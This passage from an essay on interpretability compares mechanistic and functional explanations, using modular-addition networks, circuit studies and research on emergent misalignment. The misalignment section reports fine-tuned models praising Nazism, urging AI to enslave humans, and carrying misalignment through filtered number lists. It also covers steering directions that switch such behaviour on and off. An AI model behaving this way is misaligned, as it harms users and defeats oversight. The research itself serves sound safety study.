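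In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They use this definition to test whether two networks work in the same way, without first finding out how they work. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the task. If a variant of the first network resembles the second network about as much as it resembles the first, the two networks probably share an interpretation.

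Researchers tried this test on six handwritten procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sorted the list and two counted duplicates. With 100 variants of each, the test gave high scores to networks that used the same procedure. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. On the indirect-object task, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model in place of a large one that works in the same way.

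Applying the test requires knowing which components are unimportant, so for GPT-2 and Pythia it depended on circuits that others had already found. The test also measures resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so it again relies on the assumption about linear representation.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. The explanations are compositional, which means that they describe each part of a network separately and these descriptions must combine into a description of what the whole network does. To count as faithful, a description must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does to within a fixed error *ε*. This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every part. The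 method sets this requirement before minimising length, whereas Søgaard's formula trades faithfulness against length.

They concede that the length of an explanation depends on the reader, and replace it with a measure of the network's structure that a computer can minimise. Their argument is mostly mathematical, so we don't yet know how well the measure matches what people find easy to understand. Méloux and colleagues had already doubted that simplicity could single out one explanation. It did not in their experiments, and they asked why a completely different account should be rejected for needing one more unit. Length is more promising as an answer to Sutter and colleagues if the map counts as part of the explanation, because a map that stores the right output for every swap would then be far longer than the algorithm it is supposed to support.

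## Is a functional explanation only an unfinished mechanistic one?

Suppose a language model is asked for the currency of the country where Machu Picchu is. Researchers confirm that it first recalls the country and then the currency, and they find the activations that represent "Peru". They now have at least the beginnings of a mechanistic explanation. But someone could have proposed the same two steps without looking inside the model. Did that person already have an explanation, or only an incomplete one that the researchers later finished?

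Psychologists faced this question long before AI researchers did, because they explained memory and perception by functional analysis when little was known about the brain. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor held that psychologists could do this in their own terms, whatever neuroscientists found. This independence is known as the autonomy of psychology. Piccinini and Craver (2011) rejected it in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, arguing that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in the missing structure.

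### The mechanism-sketch argument

Piccinini and Craver use "functional analysis" broadly, as Bantegnie explains in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*. The term covers dividing a capacity into simpler ones, the box-and-arrow diagrams in which psychologists divide a system into components by what they do (such as a store of familiar faces), and explanations by internal states such as beliefs and desires.

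One can reconstruct their argument like this:

1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. A functional analysis explains a capacity only if components of the system exercise the sub-capacities it names. So it describes those components, and facts about them limit which analyses can be right.
3. The analysis leaves out the components' structure, such as their location and shape. A description of a mechanism with gaps of this sort is a mechanism sketch.
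4. A mechanism sketch is an incomplete mechanistic explanation.

Therefore psychological explanations are mechanistic explanations, though incomplete ones.

Much of the argument depends on the requirement that components exercise the sub-capacities. Piccinini and Craver impose it because we otherwise couldn't tell a system's real sub-capacities from an arbitrary way of dividing up what it does. For example, one could divide a calculator's ability to add into adding before noon and adding after noon, which would be true of the calculator but explain nothing.

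One reader of *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing a draft of the paper, doubted that a functional analysis needs this mechanistic support. The reader said that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had analysed how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits, could predict people's steps with about 90 per cent accuracy. It would be a strange accident if an analysis that explained nothing predicted so well. Piccinini and Craver could agree, and say that the analysis succeeds because something in the puzzle-solvers corresponds to its steps.

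### Components without a location

Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, denies both parts of their conclusion: that psychological and neuroscientific explanations belong to the same type, and that the psychological ones are unfinished.

He responds to the claim about types by pointing out that standard examples of mechanisms depend on how their parts are shaped and arranged in space. A biologist's drawing of a synapse shows the gap between two neurons because the gap matters. In a psychologist's diagram of working memory, the length of an arrow and the shape of a box mean nothing, and a box need not correspond to any one place in the brain. Such a diagram can still describe causes. For example, economists can explain how a central bank affects the economy by setting the rate at which other banks borrow, without asking where the bank is.

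Piccinini and Craver accept that a component might be so spread out "as to defy tidy structural description". Weiskopf replies that almost every complex system would then have a mechanism, so calling psychological explanations mechanistic would tell us little. A stricter notion of mechanism would exclude many functional analyses, but if a mechanism requires only that something in the system performs the function, Piccinini and Craver's opponents already agree with them.

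A notion between the two may suit neural networks. A component's place on a chip is irrelevant to most explanations, but researchers can still require that the component be identifiable by its weights and activations. For example, Alpaca's comparison of a price with the lower limit occupies particular dimensions around layer 10. The search for those dimensions could have failed, so the claim that the analysis describes part of a mechanism is not trivial. It becomes trivial again if researchers may use any map between the analysis and the network, since Sutter and colleagues proved that under mild conditions some map will always work.

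### What counts as a gap

Weiskopf argues against the claim that functional analyses are unfinished by distinguishing two ways of improving them. A psychologist can make an analysis more precise in psychological terms, for example by saying what information a memory store holds and in what format. Or she can explain how the brain implements the store. Weiskopf thinks that explaining the implementation answers a new question. We can explain why a window broke by citing the stone that hit it, and nobody calls that explanation an unfinished sketch just because it doesn't go back to the Big Bang. If every explanation that stopped short of the lowest level were a sketch, most of neuroscience would consist of sketches too.

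His main example is the phonological loop, the part of Alan Baddeley's model of working memory that holds sounds. People find it harder to remember a list of similar-sounding words, such as "man, cat, map", than a list of words that sound different, while similarity of meaning makes no difference. In Baddeley's model, this is because the loop stores words by their sound. People turn written words into sounds by silently rehearsing them. So if people have to keep repeating an unrelated word while they read the list, the written words shouldn't reach the loop as sounds, and similar-sounding words should no longer be harder to remember, which is what experimenters found.

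In these experiments, psychologists manipulate the loop without knowing which neurons are involved. Weiskopf concludes that its components are real causes, although some philosophers worry that the neurons already cause everything the components are supposed to cause. He accepts that evidence from the brain can help show that a psychological model is correct. But the source of the evidence for an explanation doesn't determine whether the explanation is complete.

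The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro made a similar point with an experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Rumana (2025) describes in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, and then asked whether a particular number had been on it. They took as long to answer when the number had been on the list as when it hadn't.

Suppose the list has six numbers and each comparison takes 40 milliseconds. Someone who stops at a match needs 3.5 comparisons on average when the number is on the list and 6 when it isn't, so she should answer 100 milliseconds faster when the answer is yes. Someone who always checks the whole list needs 6 comparisons either way, so her times should be equal. Sternberg found equal times and concluded that people check the whole list. It is hard to see what a description of their neurons would add to this explanation.

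Rumana concedes the point and uses it to identify where Piccinini and Craver's argument still holds. Sternberg asks why the times were equal rather than different, and one functional fact answers this contrastive question. Rumana also concedes that the argument fails for explanations of general types of behaviour, because the same functional facts may hold for people whose brains differ. She defends it only for complete explanations of single events. The poison is enough to explain why Socrates died rather than lived, but a complete explanation of his death would cover everything that made a difference to how it happened, including structure.

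This rescues the argument but greatly limits its use, at least for AI, because hardly anyone asks for everything that made a difference to a single output. The loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approved her, and a developer wants to know why a model fails on one kind of input and not another.

### Tasks and intentions

Even for complete explanations of single events, Rumana thinks a functional analysis may contain something that a mechanism does not, namely the task. In Sternberg's experiment, ink marks on paper stood for numbers, and his instructions determined which of two levers was the right one to pull. None of this depended on the participants' brains. She argues that a functional analysis matches the structure of the task to steps in the person, and so explains how people manage to give correct answers. If so, functional analysis and mechanistic explanation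 do not describe the same kind of dependence, though her version of the argument requires that they do.

Rumana defends this only on the condition that tasks are independent of the mechanisms that perform them. Some philosophers would instead define a task by what a mechanism does or evolved to do. Her condition seems easy to meet in arithmetic, where 5 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 7 whatever a network computes. But a mechanist could accept that and say the task is only part of the question, which is how the network gets from its input to an answer that happens to meet an outside standard. The explanation could still be entirely mechanistic. Rumana needs the task to be part of the explanation as well, which is harder to establish.

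Bantegnie is sympathetic to the idea that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, but he objects to how Piccinini and Craver support it. The idea is a claim about what psychologists' explanations are, while their reasons concern what those explanations should be and how psychologists should support them. Perhaps psychologists should care more about the brain, but it doesn't follow that their existing theories are already about the brain.

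Many functional analyses contain no terms for parts of the brain. Bantegnie argues that these can count as sketches only if the people who wrote them intended to refer to neural structures. One could look for evidence of this intention by checking whether psychologists gradually replaced their functional terms with terms for such structures.

By this standard, AI research contains functional explanations of both sorts. Wang and colleagues' term "name movers" describes a function, but it also refers to particular attention heads in GPT-2 small. McCoy and colleagues explained GPT-4's errors by what its training had rewarded, without referring to any of its parts. It would be odd to call their account a sketch of a mechanism, since they did not try to describe one.

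### The clock and the pizza

The traditional argument for autonomy is multiple realisation, in which different mechanisms carry out the same function. If creatures with very different brains can all remember a list, a generalisation about memory may hold for all of them while no generalisation about neurons does. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that such generalisations are unreliable. Jade, for instance, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and what we learn from samples of one may not be true of the other.

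This is hard to settle by comparing brains, but researchers can train many networks on one task and inspect them all. Zhong, Liu and colleagues did so for addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Some of their networks seemed to add angles on a circle, the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found. Others seemed to use a procedure that nobody had described before. Zhong and colleagues called the first procedure the clock and the second the pizza.

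A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two numbers it has to add. On a clock face, the halfway point between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. So does the halfway point between 12 and 4, though it is nearer the centre. The halfway point between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and their halfway points lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

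The two procedures give a possible answer *c* these scores, where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers if they are arranged in order:

clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)  
pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It makes the score of the right answer depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

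| Numbers | Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The last pair shows the weakness of the pizza. The numbers 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, but 1 and 7 have the same halfway point and a different sum, 8. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensated for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, whereas a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

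They had several other reasons to think that the procedures differed. When they isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Which procedure a network used also seemed to depend on its design. The clock adds angles, which requires the multiplication that attention can supply, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network could use attention, they found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock as attention increased. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of attention. These results cover only networks that arranged the numbers in neat circles, which about two thirds of their one-layer networks did not do.

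If this is right, "it adds modulo 59" is true of all these networks, but it describes what we want to explain. A functional analysis that explains how they add has to name the steps, and these differ between networks that give the same answers. This only partly supports Piccinini and Craver's view that we need to know about components to tell correct analyses from incorrect ones, because we can also see the difference in the networks' output scores. A pizza network favours the right answer less strongly when the numbers are far apart, and we can observe this much as Sternberg observed response times.

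### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* instead treats the clock and the pizza as versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If we know that a number below 91 leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it can only be 10. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and several frequencies together make one answer stand out clearly. The groups in a network are only approximate, because its frequencies need not divide the modulus. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks in the study fitted this well.

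Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and claim that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind, and grouped the units by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a flat disc, as we would expect if the network had added the two points on the circle. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The units in the supposed clock were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to identify a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

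However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find differences between the two kinds of network. The differences were statistically clear but small on most of their measures, though they rated the difference on one of the measures introduced by Zhong and colleagues as very strong. They also found that a few units in the networks with full attention responded to the sum of the two numbers, as a clock's would. So the dispute is partly about what the networks compute and partly about how much detail a description can leave out and still describe the same algorithm.

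The autonomy of functional explanation does not depend much on the outcome. If there are two algorithms, the same behaviour has two functional explanations, and we have to find out which is true of a given network. If there is one, the same functional explanation holds for networks with different designs and different frequencies, which is traditional multiple realisation. Piccinini and Craver can accept either result, because a sketch may have more than one completion. But if we want to know why all these networks need more frequencies when the modulus is larger, adding the weights of one network would not improve the answer, since the others have different weights. Leaving out the structure therefore does not make an explanation incomplete when the question is about many systems at once.

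### When the parts change and the algorithm stays

The mechanism can also change within a single network. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) studied how language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters performed tasks, such as identifying the indirect object of a sentence, at different points in training. Once a model could do a task, the algorithm stayed broadly the same for the rest of training, but a step carried out by one attention head could later be carried out by another.

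This is better evidence for autonomy than the clock and the pizza, because here the functional explanation still holds when the parts change. Someone who had explained the model's behaviour by listing particular heads might have to revise the list after further training, but could keep the explanation that the model finds the repeated name and favours the other one.

Researchers learned that the algorithm had survived by looking for the components that carried it out at different points in training, so the result doesn't show that they could have done without the mechanism. Weiskopf's distinction fits this case because the functional explanation can be a complete answer to how the model picks the name, even though the evidence for it came from the model's parts.

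In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues ascribed a much broader function to a set of internal representations, that of a global workspace. Psychologists use this term for a system that makes information available to many specialised processes at once. The term describes a function, so it could apply to both a brain and a network even if they had no parts in common. The functional claim would be supported if many different abilities used the information in these representations and changed when someone altered it. A structural account would identify which activations carry the representations and which weights the rest of the network uses to read them. It could undermine the functional claim, because tracing the connections might show that what looked like one workspace was several separate systems, each serving a few abilities.

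## What does each kind of explanation say about a model trained on insecure code?

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, to write insecure code. They trained it on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, recommended crimes and praised Nazi ideology. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In AI research, "misaligned" describes behaviour that conflicts with what people want from a system.

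Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reported these results in a journal and added new experiments. Their main test had eight open questions, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?" They had GPT-4o grade each answer for harm and coherence, and discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

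These figures depend heavily on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on insecure code and found an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as discrimination, increased.

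### What changed, and compared with what

One could try to explain a single harmful answer, or the fine-tuned model's general tendency to give them. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that the explanandum should be the shift from one model to the other. If *B* is the measured rate of some behaviour, a shift has occurred when

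|*B*(after) − *B*(before)| > *ε*,

where *ε* is the smallest change that matters for the purpose at hand.

They argue that most methods look only at the model after training, and so can't separate what training changed from what was already there. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice and scored how much each word of a prompt contributed to the model's answer. In the fine-tuned model, "headache" scored highest. When they subtracted the original model's scores, "mild" had gained the most, which makes more sense in a model that has learned to play down symptoms. Of the 20 internal features that had changed most, eight had become weaker. None of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone who examined only that model would have missed them.

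In van Fraassen's terms, this is a proposal about the contrast: why does the model answer like this rather than as it did before? The complaint seems right, but "before" is not the only useful contrast, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's earlier training. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore ask for a placebo as well, meaning a model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. The effect of the bad content is then

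[*B*(bad) − *B*(before)] − [*B*(placebo) − *B*(before)] = *B*(bad) − *B*(placebo),

and the original model drops out. Schreiber and Goldstein measure this difference, with secure code as the placebo.

Their medical example explains only a narrow change, though. They trained a model on bad medical advice and then asked it for medical advice, so they did not explain the spread to other subjects, which is the puzzling part of emergent misalignment. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the behaviour that developers train into a model from the side effects of training, and asks for explanations of the side effects.

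Misbehaviour can also spread differently in models with the same overall rate. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in 104 fine-tuned models and compared pairs of models that had the same rate on the eight questions. In 68 per cent of these pairs, at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. An explanation of the overall rate may therefore not explain why one model deceives people and another discriminates against them.

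### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues trained several control models to find out which part of the data mattered:

| Training examples | What differs from the main experiment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary request, insecure code | Nothing | 20% misaligned answers |
| Ordinary request, secure code | The code | No similar effect |
| Explicit request for insecure code, for example for teaching, and the same insecure code | The request | No similar effect |
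| Harmful request, compliant answer | Both | The model complies with harmful requests, but without the broad misalignment |

The third row supports the counterfactual that if the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a class, GPT-4o would not have become broadly misaligned in this way. The researchers trained that other model, so nobody needs to judge which possible world is closest. The counterfactual also identifies a cause in training, since changing the requests changed how the model turned out. Neither insecure code nor ordinary requests are enough on their own to produce the effect.

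Betley and colleagues infer that what matters is the intent the examples imply. An assistant that slips a security hole into an unsuspecting user's code seems to mean harm, while one that writes the same code for a teacher is being helpful.

However, changing the wording of the requests changes both the implied intent and how much the model has to learn. Suppose a model chooses between a secure and an insecure answer, and gives the insecure one probability *p*. Training on the insecure answer minimises −log *p*, and each step raises that answer's score relative to the secure one's in proportion to 1 − *p*. With invented numbers, *p* might be 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.7 after a teacher's request, so the push would be 0.98 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Perhaps the teaching model stayed harmless because training hardly had to change it. The last row of the table suggests this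 isn't the full explanation, since a model that learns to comply with requests it used to refuse also has a lot to learn. A better test would vary the stated purpose while keeping *p* the same.

Another result is harder to explain by implied intent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a GPT-4.1 model on insecure code and then had it generate lists of numbers. They removed every list that contained a number with sinister associations, such as 666, and found that training on the rest could still cause misalignment. It is hard to see what intent those lists could imply, so implied intent may be one training cause of misalignment but is unlikely to be the only one.

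Betley and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on the safety training that chat models receive. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without that training also became misaligned. However, the researchers had to embed the questions in a programming task to get answers, and this makes it harder to separate insecure code from broader misalignment.

The controls are the most useful explanation for someone assembling a training set, because they predict which changes to the data will prevent the harm. They do not explain how training on insecure code changes the model's answers about money.

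### Features for villains and for sarcasm

A team at OpenAI looked for the answer inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, and then used it as follows:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
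2. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model and selected the ten that most strongly made it misaligned. They also subtracted these directions from the activations of misaligned models.
3. They read the texts that activated the ten features most.

The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature's direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in fine-tuned models.

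The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to write such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens the features for these characters because they make the bad answers more probable, and the stronger features then affect answers on every subject. If this is right, a feature might reveal the problem before the behaviour does. In their experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached between 25 and 75 per cent. No one would have expected this from the control datasets or from a description of the model's character.

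For now this is a mechanism sketch, because the experiments identify features that make a difference but not how the altered weights activate them or how later layers turn them into an answer. Wang and colleagues say the next step may have to involve studying circuits. The ten features also have different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features could produce factual errors.

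Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found something simpler in smaller models, as the OpenAI paper recounts. They averaged a fine-tuned model's activations *a* over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones:

*v* = mean(*a* | misaligned) − mean(*a* | aligned)

Adding *v* to an aligned model's activations made it misaligned. One can also remove the direction by replacing *a* with *a* − (*a* · *v̂*)*v̂*, where *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1. Removing it made models more aligned, including models trained on different datasets. The directions from these models were similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

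*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model. The study found a small set of directions in a model before it was fine-tuned. Blocking them in the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent.

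Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that all such models share one direction. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3 per cent. Removing an irrelevant direction should have had very little effect, so the insecure-code direction may have carried something that was suppressing the misalignment.

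That conflicts with the claim of a universal direction, at least for this model, but less clearly with the persona subspace. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but lie in the same plane, so blocking the whole plane could stop two kinds of misalignment when blocking either direction alone would not stop both. The OpenAI team's evidence also comes from GPT-4o, which may differ from Olmo. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even similar directions leave open whether the same components are at work in each model.

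### Has the model taken on a character?

People who read the misaligned answers tend to describe the model as playing a villain. This is an explanation from Dennett's intentional stance, and it shows what enslaving humans, fraud and bad code have in common, which a list of features doesn't. It also predicts that the model will behave badly in new situations in the way such a character would.

The "toxic persona" feature fits this description, and so does some of what reasoning models write. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", whereas the original model tended to call itself ChatGPT. A chain of thought can be a poor record of what produced an answer, but here it agrees with the evidence from the activations.

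Li and colleagues think it is a mistake to explain the harmful answers by saying that the model has adopted a villain persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the centre of the training prompts in the model's activations, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, questions nearer the centre tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. On a wider set of questions, they also compared four models that were instructed to be evil, without fine-tuning, with the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. The correlation averaged −0.08 for the instructed models, ranging from −0.66 to +0.69, and −0.75 for the fine-tuned models.

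These correlations overstate how precisely harmfulness can be predicted for a single question, because they are between averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at whichever layer gave the best result. The comparison is also evidence only against the idea that the model plays a character who is equally wicked everywhere. People can be ruthless at work and kind at home, and a fine-tuned model might similarly play a villain more strongly when a question resembles its training data.

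But then the prediction comes from the distance, not the villain. The villain also doesn't help explain why the format of the data matters so much. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by about half on average. Betley and colleagues found that putting their questions in a Python template raised the rate of misalignment in every model they had trained on insecure code, even ones that had seemed unaffected. Their models also kept refusing openly harmful requests, which we wouldn't expect of a villain. We can always revise the character to fit, for example by supposing that the villain is secretive and responds to format, but if we do that after each experiment, we can't use the character to predict results.

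Attempts to undo the training have had similar results. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to 0.1 per cent with 120 examples of secure code, which might suggest that the misaligned persona had gone. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues used more examples in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training a GPT-4o model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but with a system prompt about coding it again gave a substantial number on two of them. Li and colleagues' account would lead us to expect misalignment in that setting.

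### Why not just learn the narrow task?

Another functional explanation starts from what training optimises, as McCoy and colleagues did for GPT-4. The loss is computed only on the answers in the training data, which are all code. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless could in principle do as well on that data as one that is harmful everywhere. As with the frog that snaps at flies, success fits both descriptions, so something other than the examples must explain why training favours the broadly harmful model.

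Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is easier to learn. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they found that it reaches a lower loss than the narrow one, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary training text. Wang and colleagues' work with reinforcement learning also suggests that the broad solution is easier to learn. Rewarding bad answers in one domain was enough to cause broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and conveys far less information than a worked example.

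This account explains why training produced this change rather than the one the developers asked for. It predicts that if developers add pressure to keep a model harmless outside of code, the model will misbehave only on code and will fit its training data slightly less well. The account is compatible with the persona features, because a direction that already affects many answers could make the broad solution easy to learn.

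The timing fits less well with the idea that being bad in general is the easiest way to learn insecure code, because we would then expect the misalignment to appear along with the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the skill came first. In one run, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40 with no significant misalignment, and then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, stopping early could prevent it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is a result of overtraining.

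Betley and colleagues had also found, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, that the skill began to diverge between secure and insecure models before the misalignment did. But the skill kept improving afterwards, so they doubted that early stopping would be a solution. The two groups may disagree about this because they used different models.

The late onset may also be partly due to how misalignment was measured. Finding "no significant misalignment" in a few hundred answers doesn't rule out a small amount, and the toxic persona feature can rise well before misaligned answers appear. If the feature were already rising at step 8, the claim that the broad solution is easier could still be right. If it stayed flat until the model had learned to write insecure code, we would need to explain why further training produced a broader solution when the narrow one already worked.

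Disputes like this are hard to settle at present because, as Domingues and colleagues observe, each account rests on its own combination of data, models and training methods. Any account will also have to explain why, in their own comparison, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any of the 13 datasets, although the training had converged. They suspect a structural reason. Their fine-tuning method adjusts only selected parts of a network, and in 48 of this model's 64 layers it did not adjust the parts that move information between positions in the text. If they are right, an explanation of why this model stayed harmless has to mention its components. The character it might have adopted and the intent behind the data would not help explain the result, since the same datasets changed the other models.

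## Which kind of explanation serves which purpose?

A developer assembling training data can learn from the insecure-code experiments which examples to leave out. A developer who wants an early warning can monitor the toxic persona feature. This suggests that the best kind of explanation depends on its purpose, and philosophers have based schemes for explaining AI on that idea.

### Matching questions to people

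Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) turns Marr's levels of analysis into four questions about a program. It identifies who asks them using a list by Tomsett and colleagues of the people who deal with a machine learning system. The example in that list is also a loan program.

| Question | What answers it | Who mostly asks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the program do? | Which outputs it gives for which inputs | The clerk who enters the data |
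| Why does it do that? | The regularity in the world that its behaviour tracks | Loan officers, applicants, regulators |
| How does it do it? | The steps between input and output | Software engineers |
| Where does it do it? | The hardware that carries out the steps | Hardware engineers |

A clerk using a loan-risk program needs to know what format it requires for a date of birth. A loan officer needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk, and a regulator wants to know whether the program associates a foreign birthplace with risk. An engineer may need to find out that the program sorts applicants into its own categories. Zednik imagines one that roughly corresponds to "foolhardy" and includes people who once fell for a Ponzi scheme.

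Zednik uses "why" more narrowly than most people do. He illustrates it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. In its training pictures, all the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Saying that it labelled the tanks correctly answers the what-question, but an answer to the why-question has to refer to the weather in the pictures. Zednik concludes that applicants and regulators mostly need to examine the world in which the program learned and operates, and that it is mainly engineers who need to look inside the program.

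This seems right about what the answer should include, but it doesn't explain how to find it. To learn that the network tracks clouds, we have to find out which parts of a picture its output depends on. Zednik himself suggests using heatmaps for this, and the method he describes calculates them from the network's weights and activations.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by what they help someone to change, an idea that comes from Woodward's account of causes:

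- Diagnostic explanations identify what led a trained model to a particular output, for someone who wants to change that output.
- Expectation explanations describe how a model behaves in general, for someone who is choosing or altering its design.
- Explication explanations make an output understandable to a particular audience, so what one changes is the presentation.
- Role explanations justify using the model in its social setting, for someone who can change the rules or the human supervision.

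If a patient gets the wrong medicine, finding out whether a doctor prescribed it does not tell us whether a diagnostic test failed, or vice versa. Yao also compares most existing methods to an aircraft's flight recorder. Crash investigators need the recording, but they also have to look at the pilots, the maintenance crew and the operating procedures.

Yao does not treat the four as independent, since an explanation that people understand is no good if it misdescribes the model. But the scheme overstates what some methods can do. Yao lists LIME as a diagnostic method that identifies the inputs behind an output, yet Slack and colleagues built classifiers that caused it to give misleading explanations. Users can learn from a scheme like this what to ask for, but it takes experiments to find out whether a method delivers it and whether another kind of explanation would have served them better.

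### What an applicant can demand in the EU

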